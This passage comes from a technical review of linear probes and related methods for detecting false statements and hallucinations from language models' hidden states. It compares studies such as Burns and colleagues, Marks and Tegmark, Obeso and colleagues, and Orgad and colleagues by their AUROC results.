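A z of 0 gives 50%, a z of 2 gives 88% and a z of −2 gives 12%. Training looks for the weights that make the average of the following loss as small as possible, where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one:

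loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

A true statement adds a loss of about 0.11 if its p is 0.9, and 2.30 if its p is 0.1. Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, which is the average of (p − y) × h over all the statements. Each true statement that scores too low therefore moves the weights towards its hidden state, and each false statement that scores too high moves them away from its hidden state.

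A probe with thousands of weights, trained on only a few thousand statements, can fit chance patterns in its training data. The standard remedy, L2 regularization, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, a strong penalty raised the average AUROC from 0.928 to 0.952.

The difference-of-means probe needs no such search. It averages the hidden states of the true statements, does the same for the false ones, and uses the line between the two averages:

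direction = mean of true − mean of false

score = direction · h

threshold = direction · (midpoint between the two means)

The dot stands for multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose that hidden states have only two numbers, and that the true statements average (2, 1) and the false ones (0, 0). The direction is then (2, 1). The midpoint between the averages is (1, 0.5), which scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, so 2.5 is the threshold. A new claim with the hidden state (0.5, 1) scores 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.0, which is below the threshold, so the program flags it as false. Because low scores indicate false claims here, computing an AUROC as defined earlier requires reversing the sign of each score first.

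Using the midpoint as the threshold assigns each claim to the group whose average is closer. It suits a user who minds false alarms and missed errors equally. Someone more worried about missed errors could raise the threshold to 3.0. With real hidden states, scoring a claim takes a few thousand multiplications, which is negligible compared with running the language model.

The simple version ignores how much the hidden states vary for reasons unrelated to truth. Suppose that the first number also depends on the topic, so that its variance within each group is 4, compared with 1 for the second number. The first number is then a less reliable guide, and the corrected probe divides each part of the direction by its variance, giving (0.5, 1). The midpoint now scores 1.0 and the claim at (0.5, 1) scores 1.25, so the same claim passes. When the numbers vary together, the correction uses the full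 covariance matrix, Σ:

corrected score = direction · Σ⁻¹h

This is linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1936. Marks and Tegmark used the correction only when the new statements came from the same set as the training statements, because the unrelated variation may differ in other sets.

Logistic regression makes a similar adjustment automatically. Marks and Tegmark prove that with unlimited data and the same covariance in both groups, it finds the same direction as the corrected probe. The adjustment makes it good at classifying, but also tilts the direction away from other features, so that direction may not be the one along which the model represents truth.

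Researchers compared how strongly the difference-of-means and logistic regression directions affect a model by adding each to the hidden states of false statements and measuring how far the model's verdict moved towards "TRUE". A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model became as confident as it is for a true statement. In a LLaMA-2 model with 13 billion parameters, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.85 and the logistic regression direction 0.33, although the two probes classified statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the scores were closer, 0.81 and 0.61. But a direction found by comparing likely with unlikely text, rather than true with false statements, also scored 0.70 in the smaller model. A direction's ability to move the verdict is therefore weak evidence that it represents truth.

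### Learning with and without labels

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was a small nonlinear neural network with three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Their more lasting contribution was a stricter test. They trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing facts about cities or animals. It reached 71% accuracy using the internal states of OPT-6.7b. As a control, they trained an identical classifier on sentence representations from BERT, an older and smaller language model. That classifier reached only 54%, which suggests that the OPT-6.7b result didn't come from obvious clues in the wording.

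In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to train a probe without labels. They were concerned about questions that people can't reliably grade, and about models that learn to repeat human mistakes. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that if a statement is true, its negation is false.

The method starts with yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes out each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". The model reads both versions. The two hidden states differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so the method subtracts the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimizes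 the sum of two losses, averaged over all the questions:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The first loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second loss penalizes that. If a probe gives 0.8 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No", the losses are 0.01 and 0.09, a total of 0.10. A probe that gives 0.5 to both has a total of 0.25, and one that gives 0.95 and 0.05 has a total of 0.0025. To answer a question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first example, these are 0.8 and 0.7, which average to 0.75, so the answer is "Yes".

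Burns and colleagues compared contrast-consistent search with asking the models directly. Over ten sets of questions and five models, it was right 71.2% of the time on average, while the models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time. Logistic regression, which uses labels, reached 83.7%. In another test, they put wrongly answered questions before the real one. This cut the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy didn't fall.

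The method can't avoid labels completely. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves both losses almost unchanged, so training doesn't determine which end of the direction means true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, but they also outline a way to decide using compound statements.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) raised a deeper objection. Negating a statement flips its truth, but it also flips many other things, such as whether a particular person would agree with it. If f is the value, 1 or 0, of any yes-or-no feature of the questions, a probe that sets p⁺ = f and p⁻ = 1 − f has a consistency loss of [f − f]² = 0. Its confidence loss is also zero, because one of its two probabilities is always 0. The loss function therefore can't distinguish truth from an arbitrary feature.

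The proof shows that such probes are possible, but not that training will find them. To test this, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), while many of the trained probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

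The method worked well on the original texts, so it can find the right feature when no other feature is more prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, but that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. A user without labels can't tell whether the method has found knowledge or something else.

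Marks and Tegmark went back to using labels and focused on the quality of the statements. They used short, uncontroversial sentences from fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". They added negated versions, such as the false statement "The city of Paris is not in France", so that a probe couldn't rely on a close association between two names. They also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text. On sets where true statements tended to be less likely, these probes did worse than chance at telling true from false, so a probe that succeeds there must be using something other than the text's probability. Their statements were still too simple to show whether a probe detects truth or what is commonly believed.

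### Probes that predict uncertainty

Another way to avoid correctness labels is to train the probe to predict something that can be measured from the model's own behaviour. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer.

For each training question, the model writes one answer, and a program stores a hidden state from that run. The model then answers ten more times with random sampling, and the program computes the semantic entropy of those answers. It labels each question as high or low in entropy, choosing the cut-off that makes the values within each group as similar as possible. If five questions had entropies of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.5 and 1.8, the cut-off would fall between 0.3 and 1.5. Logistic regression then learns to predict the label from the hidden state, so the probe can classify new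 questions without repeated sampling.

Across several models and sets of questions, the probes predicted whether entropy was high or low with AUROCs from about 0.7 to 0.95. They did nearly as well at the last token of the question as at the end of the answer, which means that much of the model's uncertainty can be read before it writes anything. One of the highest scores, on a set of biomedical questions, is explained by the many questions that needed only a yes or no. Those answers leave little room for different meanings, so a probe could do well just by recognizing such questions.

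Kossen and colleagues ran a better test of whether the probes track uncertainty, using trivia questions with and without a helpful passage. Adding the passage raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, even though it was trained only on questions without passages.

A probe trained to predict semantic entropy takes little compute and doesn't need answers marked as correct or incorrect. Like semantic entropy itself, though, it misses errors that the model repeats in every sample, because those errors get the training label "low entropy".

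### Why training might produce a truth signal

A simple weighted sum of a language model's hidden states can separate true statements from false ones, which is surprising because the model learns to predict text without labels for which statements are true. Azaria and Mitchell suggested that representing whether a statement is true helps a model predict the text that follows. "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by a remark that this is an old misconception, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by a discussion of the other planets.

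Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, used a related idea to build a model small enough to analyse. They started from the observation that false statements tend to appear together. In a collection of news articles, annotators had marked about 2.1% of the reported events as certainly not having happened. If these events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high. A model can therefore improve its predictions by assigning a higher probability to false statements after one has already appeared.

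The toy model is a one-layer transformer that reads four-token sequences such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". Each subject has one correct attribute. Usually both attributes in a sequence are correct, but in a small share of sequences both are random. To predict the fourth token well, the model has to use both the third token's correct attribute and whether the first pair was true, because "Tokyo" is almost certain to follow a true pair, while any attribute could follow a random one.

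The trained model detects a false pair through cancellation. Roughly, "France" contributes its remembered attribute minus itself, and an attribute contributes its remembered subject minus itself. With all the contributions at equal strength, the two pairs give:

- France and Paris: (Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0
- France and Rome: (Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome), in which nothing cancels

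Each name here stands for a separate direction in the hidden state, so the first sum is a vector of length 0 and the second is a vector of length 2. A linear probe can't use this difference in length directly, because the leftovers point in a different direction for each false pair. But the model then applies layer normalization, which rescales every hidden state to the same length. This makes the other parts of the hidden state smaller when there are leftovers than when there are none, and a linear probe can detect that difference. The same rescaling makes the model's next prediction more confident after a true pair. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in this model, true and false pairs are linearly separable with the normalization step but not without it.

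Ravfogel and colleagues also found that the linear truth signal emerges after the model has memorized the facts. When 99% of the training sequences were true, the model memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches, but the signal emerged only after about 7,500. Small transformers with the usual feed-forward layers showed the same order when trained on English sentences arranged in true or false pairs.

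Evidence from a full-sized model is more limited. Llama 3 8B gave the correct ending of a factual statement about 4.5 times less probability when the statement followed false sentences than when it followed true ones. This is consistent with the model tracking whether a text has been truthful so far, but it doesn't show that the model does so by cancellation. Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one possibility among others. In the toy model, "true" also means only the attribute that most often follows a subject in training, so a widely repeated error would count as true.

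### How much of the signal lies along one direction

If truth shifts hidden states in a consistent direction, a difference-of-means probe should capture most of what can be detected. Lee and colleagues tested this on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three sets of paired examples, one of questions and two of dialogues. They conclude that most of the signal comes from the "mean shift", their term for the difference between the average hidden states of accurate and false answers.

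| What the classifier used | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden state with the mean-shift direction removed | 0.499 |
| Mean-shift direction alone | 0.834 |
| Mean-shift direction with a covariance correction | 0.920 |
| Full hidden state, regularized logistic regression | 0.952 |

The collapse to 0.499 is less striking than it looks, because it follows almost automatically from the mathematics. Removing the direction makes the two averages equal. When all the weights are zero, the gradient of logistic regression depends only on the difference between those averages, which is now zero, so training leaves the weights at zero and the probe performs at chance. The same would happen with any property that a linear probe can detect.

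The other rows are better evidence. The direction alone provides about three quarters of the full probe's advantage over guessing, although it accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the hidden states. Most of the rest comes from correcting for unrelated variation, as in the two-number example, rather than from a more complicated pattern. A small neural network did no better than logistic regression, and their AUROCs differed by at most 0.002. For examples of this kind, elaborate classifiers offer little benefit, but the plain difference of means leaves noticeable signal unused.

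The result covers only answers that the researchers supplied. In a small trial, Lee and colleagues took a direction derived from supplied answers and applied it to answers that a Qwen model had written itself. The AUROC dropped from 0.943 to 0.477, no better than guessing. Directions from different sets of examples also had little in common.

### Labels as the reference standard

A truthfulness probe's only reference standard is the set of labels used to train it. In the studies above, these labels came from reference tables, human checkers and other language models. Kossen and colleagues graded short answers by how much their wording overlapped with an answer key, and used GPT-4 to grade longer ones. They note that correctness labels are external to the model and can be noisy.

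A probe can learn errors in its labels, and testing may not reveal them. If a grader accepts a popular misconception as correct, the probe learns to score it highly, and a test that uses the same grader counts that score as a success. Contrast-consistent search was an attempt to avoid relying on labels, but even when a probe divides true and false statements perfectly into two groups, it takes information from outside the model to tell which group is true.

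## How well the signals separate false statements from accurate ones

A probe is worth building only if it outperforms signals that are easier to obtain, such as token probabilities. On models of about 7 billion parameters, reported AUROCs for probes range from 0.66 to 0.98. Much of that spread comes from differences in the test material, especially who wrote the false statements and which questions the researchers kept. Most of these tests also used material similar to the probes' training data, which usually makes the task easier.

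### Invented details in long answers

A chatbot's answer often runs to several paragraphs and mixes accurate and invented details, so one score for the whole answer is of little use. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) scored each token as the model generated it, focusing on entities, meaning names, places, dates, quantities and citations that someone can look up.

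The researchers asked models thousands of questions about specialist topics, famous people, research literature and court cases, and requested as many specific details as possible. Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, then picked out every entity in each answer, searched the web for evidence and marked the entity as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. Anything not marked as supported counted as false, so a true detail that the search couldn't confirm got the same label as an invented one.

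To check these labels, the team had a person label 50 entities independently, and that person agreed with Claude on 84% of them. The team also planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling procedure caught 729 of them (81%), but it also flagged about 16% of the unaltered entities. Because the labels contain errors like these, even a perfect detector would score below 1.0.

The basic detector is a linear probe attached 95% of the way through the model's layers. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because an error may occupy only part of a phrase, such as the final digits in "born in 2002". A stronger version adds LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights inserted into the model's layers and trained together with the probe.

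On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the LoRA probe had an AUROC of 0.90, the plain linear probe 0.87 and semantic entropy 0.71. For each entity, semantic entropy measured how much the meaning varied across ten continuations of the answer, sampled from the point just before the entity.

The LoRA adapters that provide the extra 0.03 also change the model they monitor, which can make its answers worse. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the adapted model's answers won only 34% of comparisons with the original model's, where equal quality would give 50%. A stronger penalty for changing the model's token probabilities removed this loss of quality and lowered the AUROC by only 0.004.

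An AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many errors undetected. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of accurate entities, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the false ones, the linear probe 65% and semantic entropy 39%.

Obeso and colleagues also tested short answers to trivia questions. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the linear probe reached 0.95 and the LoRA probe 0.98, compared with 0.81 for semantic entropy and 0.84 for token entropy. This test was easier than ordinary use because the team kept only questions that the model got right on all five attempts or wrong on all five. A probe could do well by recognizing questions that the model can't answer, without detecting anything about the particular answer.

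The probes' success on mathematics was less expected, since their training data contained no mathematics problems. The solutions contained no entities to look up, so the team scored each solution by its highest-scoring token. The linear probe reached 0.86 and the LoRA probe 0.88, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy. The probes must therefore respond to something broader than invented names.

On the 8-billion-parameter model, the linear probe kept its lead only on long answers. Token entropy did slightly better on trivia (0.94 against 0.92), and semantic entropy about matched the probe on mathematics (0.85 for both). Uncertainty may be a weaker sign of error in long answers because there are many acceptable ways to continue them. Asking the model whether one of its own sentences contained a hallucination also worked much better on trivia (0.81 to 0.89) than on long answers (0.58 to 0.68).

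To test what a warning could achieve in use, Obeso and colleagues made Llama-3.3-70B stop and reply "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed 0.5. On SimpleQA, a difficult set of short factual questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9 per 100 questions, but right answers also fell, from about 21 to 10. The researchers consider this too large a loss of right answers for real use.

Because the method focuses on entities, it also doesn't reliably target false claims in which every name is real. For example, an answer can credit a real senator with blocking a real treaty that someone else blocked. Claude sometimes marked the whole phrase in such cases.

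### Scoring whole claims at lower cost

When an error lies in how real things are related, the whole claim is a more natural unit to score. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to split each long answer into short, self-contained claims, with names in place of pronouns. They then ran each claim through the model again as a separate sentence, and a probe scored the hidden state at one of the claim's tokens. In a trial on Llama 3.1 8B, probing the last token gave an AUROC of 0.80, while probing the first gave only 0.55, because its hidden state can't draw on the rest of the claim.

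The probes were trained on claims about a wide range of topics and tested on biographies of 30 people. The AUROC was 0.73 for the Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 0.74 at 8 billion, 0.75 at 70 billion and 0.76 at 405 billion. It rose with each increase in model size, but each gain was about as large as the margin of error.

These scores are modest, and the method's main attraction is that it needs little computation. A probe needs one pass through the model for each claim. The strongest competing methods sample several new answers, split those into claims too, and build a graph that links each answer to the claims it contains. A claim scores well if it is central in the graph, which roughly means that many answers repeat it. On the 405-billion-parameter model, the graph method with ten samples needed about 100 times as much computation as the probe and performed about equally well.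 The probes did better than semantic entropy and P(True), although the team had the resources to test semantic entropy on only a fifth of the claims.

The comparison leaves out the cost of labelling. Han and colleagues estimate that checking 1,000 claims by web search costs about $6.60. That is a small expense for a few thousand training claims, but it would add up if a system checked every answer that way.

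They also describe the probes as well calibrated, because discarding the lowest-scoring claims made the remaining set more accurate. That result depends only on the order of the scores, so it isn't evidence of calibration. With the 3-billion-parameter model, discarding claims by score worked better than discarding them at random only after more than 70% had been discarded.

On Llama models with 70 billion parameters, Han and colleagues' probe scored 0.75 and Obeso and colleagues' linear probe scored 0.87. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to one cause. Obeso and colleagues trained on about 25,000 labelled answers, while Han and colleagues trained on about 4,200 labelled claims for that model. Obeso and colleagues' probe also used hidden states from the original answer, where the surrounding text was available, and Han and colleagues' test texts differed more from their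 training texts.

### Where in the answer to look

In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is correct, yet many studies apply the probe to the last token of the reply. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) compared these positions in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They let four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer freely, used a language model to locate the exact answer in each reply, and trained linear probes at different tokens.

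With Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.85 at the last token of the exact answer, 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.71 at the end of the reply. On mathematics, it was 0.92, 0.72 and 0.74 at the same three positions. Simpler signals also worked better on the exact answer. For example, the lowest pre-softmax score of any chosen token gave an AUROC of 0.63 over the whole trivia reply and 0.75 over the exact answer alone.

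For this model, moving the probe to the right token gained more (0.14) than replacing the best token score with a probe (0.10). With Llama 3 8B Instruct, the probe's advantage over the best token score on trivia was only 0.04. The position may matter less for other purposes. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) examined 12 models and reports the same trends at the exact answer and at the final token, though the scores at the two positions could still differ.

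The signal also changed as Mistral-7b-instruct wrote its reply. The signal was strong just after the question, weakened as the reply began, peaked at the exact answer, and rose again less sharply near the end. Orgad and colleagues interpret the early signal as a sign of whether the model can answer the question. The peak at the exact answer can also reflect which answer the model gave.

In another experiment, they tested that distinction by sampling 30 answers to each question and choosing the one that the probe scored as most likely to be correct. This made little difference on questions the model already answered correctly most of the time. The gains were far larger on questions where right and wrong answers were about equally common, and on those where one wrong answer dominated but the right one occasionally appeared. In some of these groups of questions, accuracy on trivia rose by 30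 to 40 percentage points.

All 30 candidate answers are for the same question, so the probe can't choose between them by detecting how hard the question is. The hidden states must contain information about which answer is right that the model's usual way of choosing tokens uses poorly. Orgad and colleagues suggest that training to predict likely text may override this information. The method can't help when none of the candidates is right.

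Errors that the model repeated were harder to identify. The team trained other probes to use the hidden states of a single reply to recognize patterns in the 30 answers. These probes identified questions with more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67. Hidden states seem to offer limited help with the errors that repeated sampling misses.

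### Why hand-written statements make detection look easy

The early probe studies used statements that researchers built from tables of facts. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and got nearly the same result, an average accuracy of 83% for Llama 2-7b at its best layer. But they pointed out that replacing facts at random produces false statements such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A model is unlikely to write that sentence, so detecting it is poor evidence that a probe can detect the model's own errors.

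They made the test harder in two stages. In the first, they kept the sentence templates but chose false values to which the model gave about the same probability as the true one. They also dropped facts whose true version had a low probability under the model, on the assumption that it hadn't learned them. Accuracy was 74% for probes trained on the original statements and 77% for probes trained on the new ones.

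The team then replaced the templates with answers the models wrote themselves. Each model answered each trivia question ten times, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers against a key. The team kept only the questions that the model got right about half the time. Probes trained and tested on these answers were 59% accurate for Llama 2-7b and 58% for OPT-6.7b at their best layers, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

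A model's own errors are harder to detect than false statements made by random replacement, partly because the model picks its words from continuations to which it assigns a reasonable probability. The false statements it writes therefore tend to be plausible by its own estimates, while random replacement can also produce implausible ones.

A probe can keep much of its ability to rank statements on new text even when its old threshold no longer works. In Azaria and Mitchell's original test on 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b, the classifier using the last layer had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 62%. Its scores were generally too high, so the best threshold was about 0.87 instead of 0.5. With a threshold chosen on separate examples, accuracy rose to 71%.

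As a general estimate, 59% is too low. Servedio and colleagues tested two old, small models and used the last token, where Orgad and colleagues found a weaker signal than at the exact answer. Their choice of questions also made the task unusually hard. Each question had roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so detecting that a question was difficult didn't help. Obeso and colleagues drew on the same trivia collection, TriviaQA, but kept only questions whose answers were all right or all wrong, where detecting difficulty could be enough. Ordinary questions include both kinds, so performance in normal use probably lies between the two results.

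Some recent scores are close to perfect. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) tested three models with weights stored at reduced precision. On the HaluEval-QA question set, every probe scored at least 0.997, while methods based on sampling did no better than chance. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports about 0.98 on HaluEval with two 7-billion-parameter models.

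This wide gap would make sense if the false answers came from outside the model. Sampling new answers from the model would then give no information about the supplied answer, but a probe could still use any consistent difference in style to separate true answers from false ones. The probes that scored 0.997 on HaluEval-QA scored between 0.90 and 0.93 on TruthfulQA, which is built around popular misconceptions.

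### Probes against plain output confidence

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes also detect errors better than a model's ordinary confidence in its answer, using 500 trivia questions and seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured confidence as the probability of the answer, adjusted for length. They trained probes at the end of the question and at each of the first four tokens of the reply, and reported the result from the best position.

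Confidence had a higher AUROC than the probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The gap was smallest in Pythia-1.4B (0.75 against 0.73) and largest in Pythia-6.9B (0.76 against 0.66). For Qwen2.5-7B, the only model in the group with post-training, confidence scored 0.75 and the probe 0.67. The probe scored slightly higher in the two smallest models, which answered fewer than 14% of the questions correctly.

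The choice of token can explain much of the apparent contradiction between this result and that of Orgad and colleagues. Roy and colleagues used fixed positions, whether or not the answer appeared there. When Orgad and colleagues put their Mistral probe at the end of the trivia question or the reply, it also lost most or all of its advantage over the best token score. Roy and colleagues also had less training data, about 400 questions for each probe.

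Semantic entropy can also beat a probe on short answers. With Llama 3.2 3B, Phillips and colleagues obtained AUROCs of 0.88 for semantic entropy and 0.81 for a probe on trivia questions. On biomedical questions, semantic entropy scored 0.74 and the probe 0.67.

Roy and colleagues see the main advantage of probes as being usable before the model answers, whereas a confidence score requires the answer's tokens. For Pythia-1.4B, the probe's AUROC was 0.66 at the end of the question and 0.58 at the fourth token of the reply. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.63 to 0.60.

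These two drops were statistically significant when tested separately (p = 0.012 and p = 0.038), but the other five models showed no significant change. Roy and colleagues state that the Pythia-1.4B result remains significant after the Holm–Bonferroni correction for testing seven models. However, that correction requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/7, or about 0.007, so neither result remains significant. The evidence that the signal is strongest before the answer begins is therefore weak. Even if the pattern is real, a signal with an AUROC of 0.66 would give poor early warning of false statements.

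Combining signals may be more promising than choosing one. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) measured how often a model's sampled answers all had the same meaning when its answer was false, which makes semantic entropy zero. This happened for between 39% of false answers, on one set of ambiguous questions, and 99%, on summaries of financial documents. Token uncertainty still tended to be higher for false answers than for accurate ones in six of the seven datasets. But between 21% and 56% of these false answers had less token uncertainty than the typical accurate answer, so a combination would still miss many of them.

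### Task, method and model

The main results are AUROCs except where the table gives accuracy.

| Study and model | Task | Probe | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B | Invented entities in long answers | 0.87 linear, 0.90 LoRA | Semantic entropy 0.71 |
| Same study and model | Trivia questions answered always right or always wrong | 0.95 linear, 0.98 LoRA | Token entropy 0.84 |
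| Same study and model | Mathematics problems | 0.86 linear, 0.88 LoRA | Semantic entropy 0.79 |
| Han and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B | Claims in biographies | 0.76 | Graph method with ten samples, about equal |
| Orgad and colleagues, Mistral-7b-instruct | Trivia, at the exact answer | 0.85 | Lowest token score 0.75 |
| Servedio and colleagues, Llama 2-7b | Trivia questions answered right half the time | 59% accuracy | Guessing, about 50% |
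| Roy and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Trivia, at fixed positions | 0.67 | Output confidence 0.75 |
| Phillips and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | Trivia | 0.81 | Semantic entropy 0.88 |

Comparisons within a row are the best way to judge the method, because the probe and the baseline were tested on the same questions and labels. Probes did clearly better on long answers, where Obeso and colleagues' linear probe beat the baseline by 0.16. On short trivia answers, whether the probe or the baseline did better depended on the model and the token.

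The effect of the task is clearest when the model and method stay the same. Obeso and colleagues' linear probe scored 0.08 higher on their selected trivia questions than on long answers, and semantic entropy scored 0.10 higher. Those increases are as large as many of the differences between competing methods, so a probe that scores 0.95 in one study is not necessarily better than one that scores 0.85 in another.

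None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026, because outside researchers can read hidden states only in models whose developers publish the weights. The largest model they tested, Llama 3.1 405B, dates from 2024. Two recent papers, *MultiHaluDet* and *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), used the much smaller and older Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

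The trends with model size are too weak to predict how well detection would work on stronger models. Han and colleagues' AUROC rose by only 0.03 as the parameter count grew more than a hundredfold, and Roy and colleagues' probe did worse on Pythia-6.9B than on Pythia-1.4B. Stronger models also make fewer mistakes on standard questions, and their remaining mistakes may be harder or easier to detect than those of the models tested so far.

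## Whether the reading must come from the model that made the claim

A flow meter that has lost its thermometer shows the fault in its internal signals. A second meter on the same pipe could show that the two readings disagree, but not what had gone wrong inside the first. Truthfulness probes would be similar self-diagnostics if they needed the hidden states of the model that made the claim, the generator. Several groups have tested whether they do by attaching probes to a separate model, the observer, which only reads the generator's text.

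The generator's only advantage over another model given the same text is its weights, which store what it learned in training. Because attention never draws on later tokens, running the generator again on its prompt and answer produces the same hidden states it computed while writing the answer. Reading those states during generation therefore gives a probe no additional information.

How much it matters which model is read depends on the task. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) separates faithfulness, which is agreement with a supplied document, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. If a brochure names Sydney as Australia's capital, a summary that repeats the error is faithful but false, while changing it to Canberra would make the summary true but unsupported by the brochure. An observer that checks faithfulness has all the evidence in its input, so it only has to understand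 the text. Checking a claim made from memory might depend on what the model that made it knows.

### Checking a text against a document

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, and some of their answers add details that the documents don't contain. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) describes a detector for such answers. An observer model processes the documents, the question and the response once, without generating any text. A program averages the observer's hidden states at one middle layer over the response's tokens and compresses the average to 512 numbers. A linear probe uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the response contains something unsupported.

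The team trained its probes on 15,090 responses from RAGTruth, a collection in which people had marked the unsupported passages, and tested them on another 2,700. The responses came from six generators, including GPT-4, whose hidden states outside researchers can't read. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter observer and 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

Pooling the six generators' responses inflates these scores. Mistral 7B wrote something unsupported in 56% of its responses and GPT-4 in only 9%, so a probe can score higher by recognizing the style of an error-prone model. When the team scored each generator separately, the larger observer's AUROC averaged 0.857 and was 0.811 on GPT-4's responses.

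All six generators also appeared in the training data, so the probe could have learned patterns specific to their responses. To check, the team retrained it without one generator's responses and tested it on those responses. With training sets of equal size, the average AUROC changed by less than 0.005. RAGTruth contains a response from every generator to each prompt, so in a stricter test the team also kept the test prompts out of training. The average change was then −0.003. Allowing for variation between generators, Rathmayr and colleagues estimate that AUROC falls by no more than about 0.02 on an unseen generator.

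All six generators date from 2023, so the controls are weak evidence about newer ones. The usual threshold of 0.5 also worked badly where errors were rare. F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are faulty with the share of faulty responses that the probe flags, was 0.76 overall but only about 0.40 for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. A perfect detector would score 1. A probe also works only with the observer it was trained on, so anyone who changes the observer has to train a new probe.

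The study doesn't measure what is lost by not using the generator's own states, because the team trained no probe on them. The nearest comparison is with ReDeEP, an earlier method that uses the generator's internal signals. On responses from Llama 2 13B, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.824 and the observer probe had 0.916. But the probe learned from RAGTruth's labels and ReDeEP's score did not, which may explain the difference.

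Rathmayr and colleagues knew of no earlier probe on a separate observer model, but O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, had already tried one on news summaries and short stories. Their linear probe used the hidden state of Gemma 2 9B at the final full stop and reached F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99 on two sets of news articles. However, the unsupported sentences came from a model told to invent a detail, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that such sentences may have recognizable quirks.

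The stories were harder. Each false ending contradicted something earlier in the story, as when a bald character goes for a haircut. The 9-billion-parameter observer had an F1 of 0.75, and a 27-billion-parameter one had 0.84. Flagging every ending as false would score 0.67 on a set with equal numbers of true and false endings.

Two other experiments suggest that the probe may partly detect whether a text repeats what came before. When the team ran it on a million passages of unrelated text, the passages it scored as least suspect were full of repetition. The team also took the direction found by a probe on a smaller Gemma model and added it to that model's hidden states at the start of a news summary. A strong push in one direction led to unsupported material in 86% of the summaries, while an equally strong push the other way gave 35% but raised the repetition rate to 84%. Detecting repetition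 would help when comparing a summary with its source, but much less with a claim made from memory, which O'Neill and colleagues did not test.

*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.83 on RAGTruth with another observer, Qwen2.5-7B. It argues that an observer can be used because an unsupported answer is a mismatch between two texts, whichever model wrote it. The argument is convincing for checking answers against a document, but it also means that good scores on that task can't show whether a generator has private information about its own errors.

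### Checking claims made from memory

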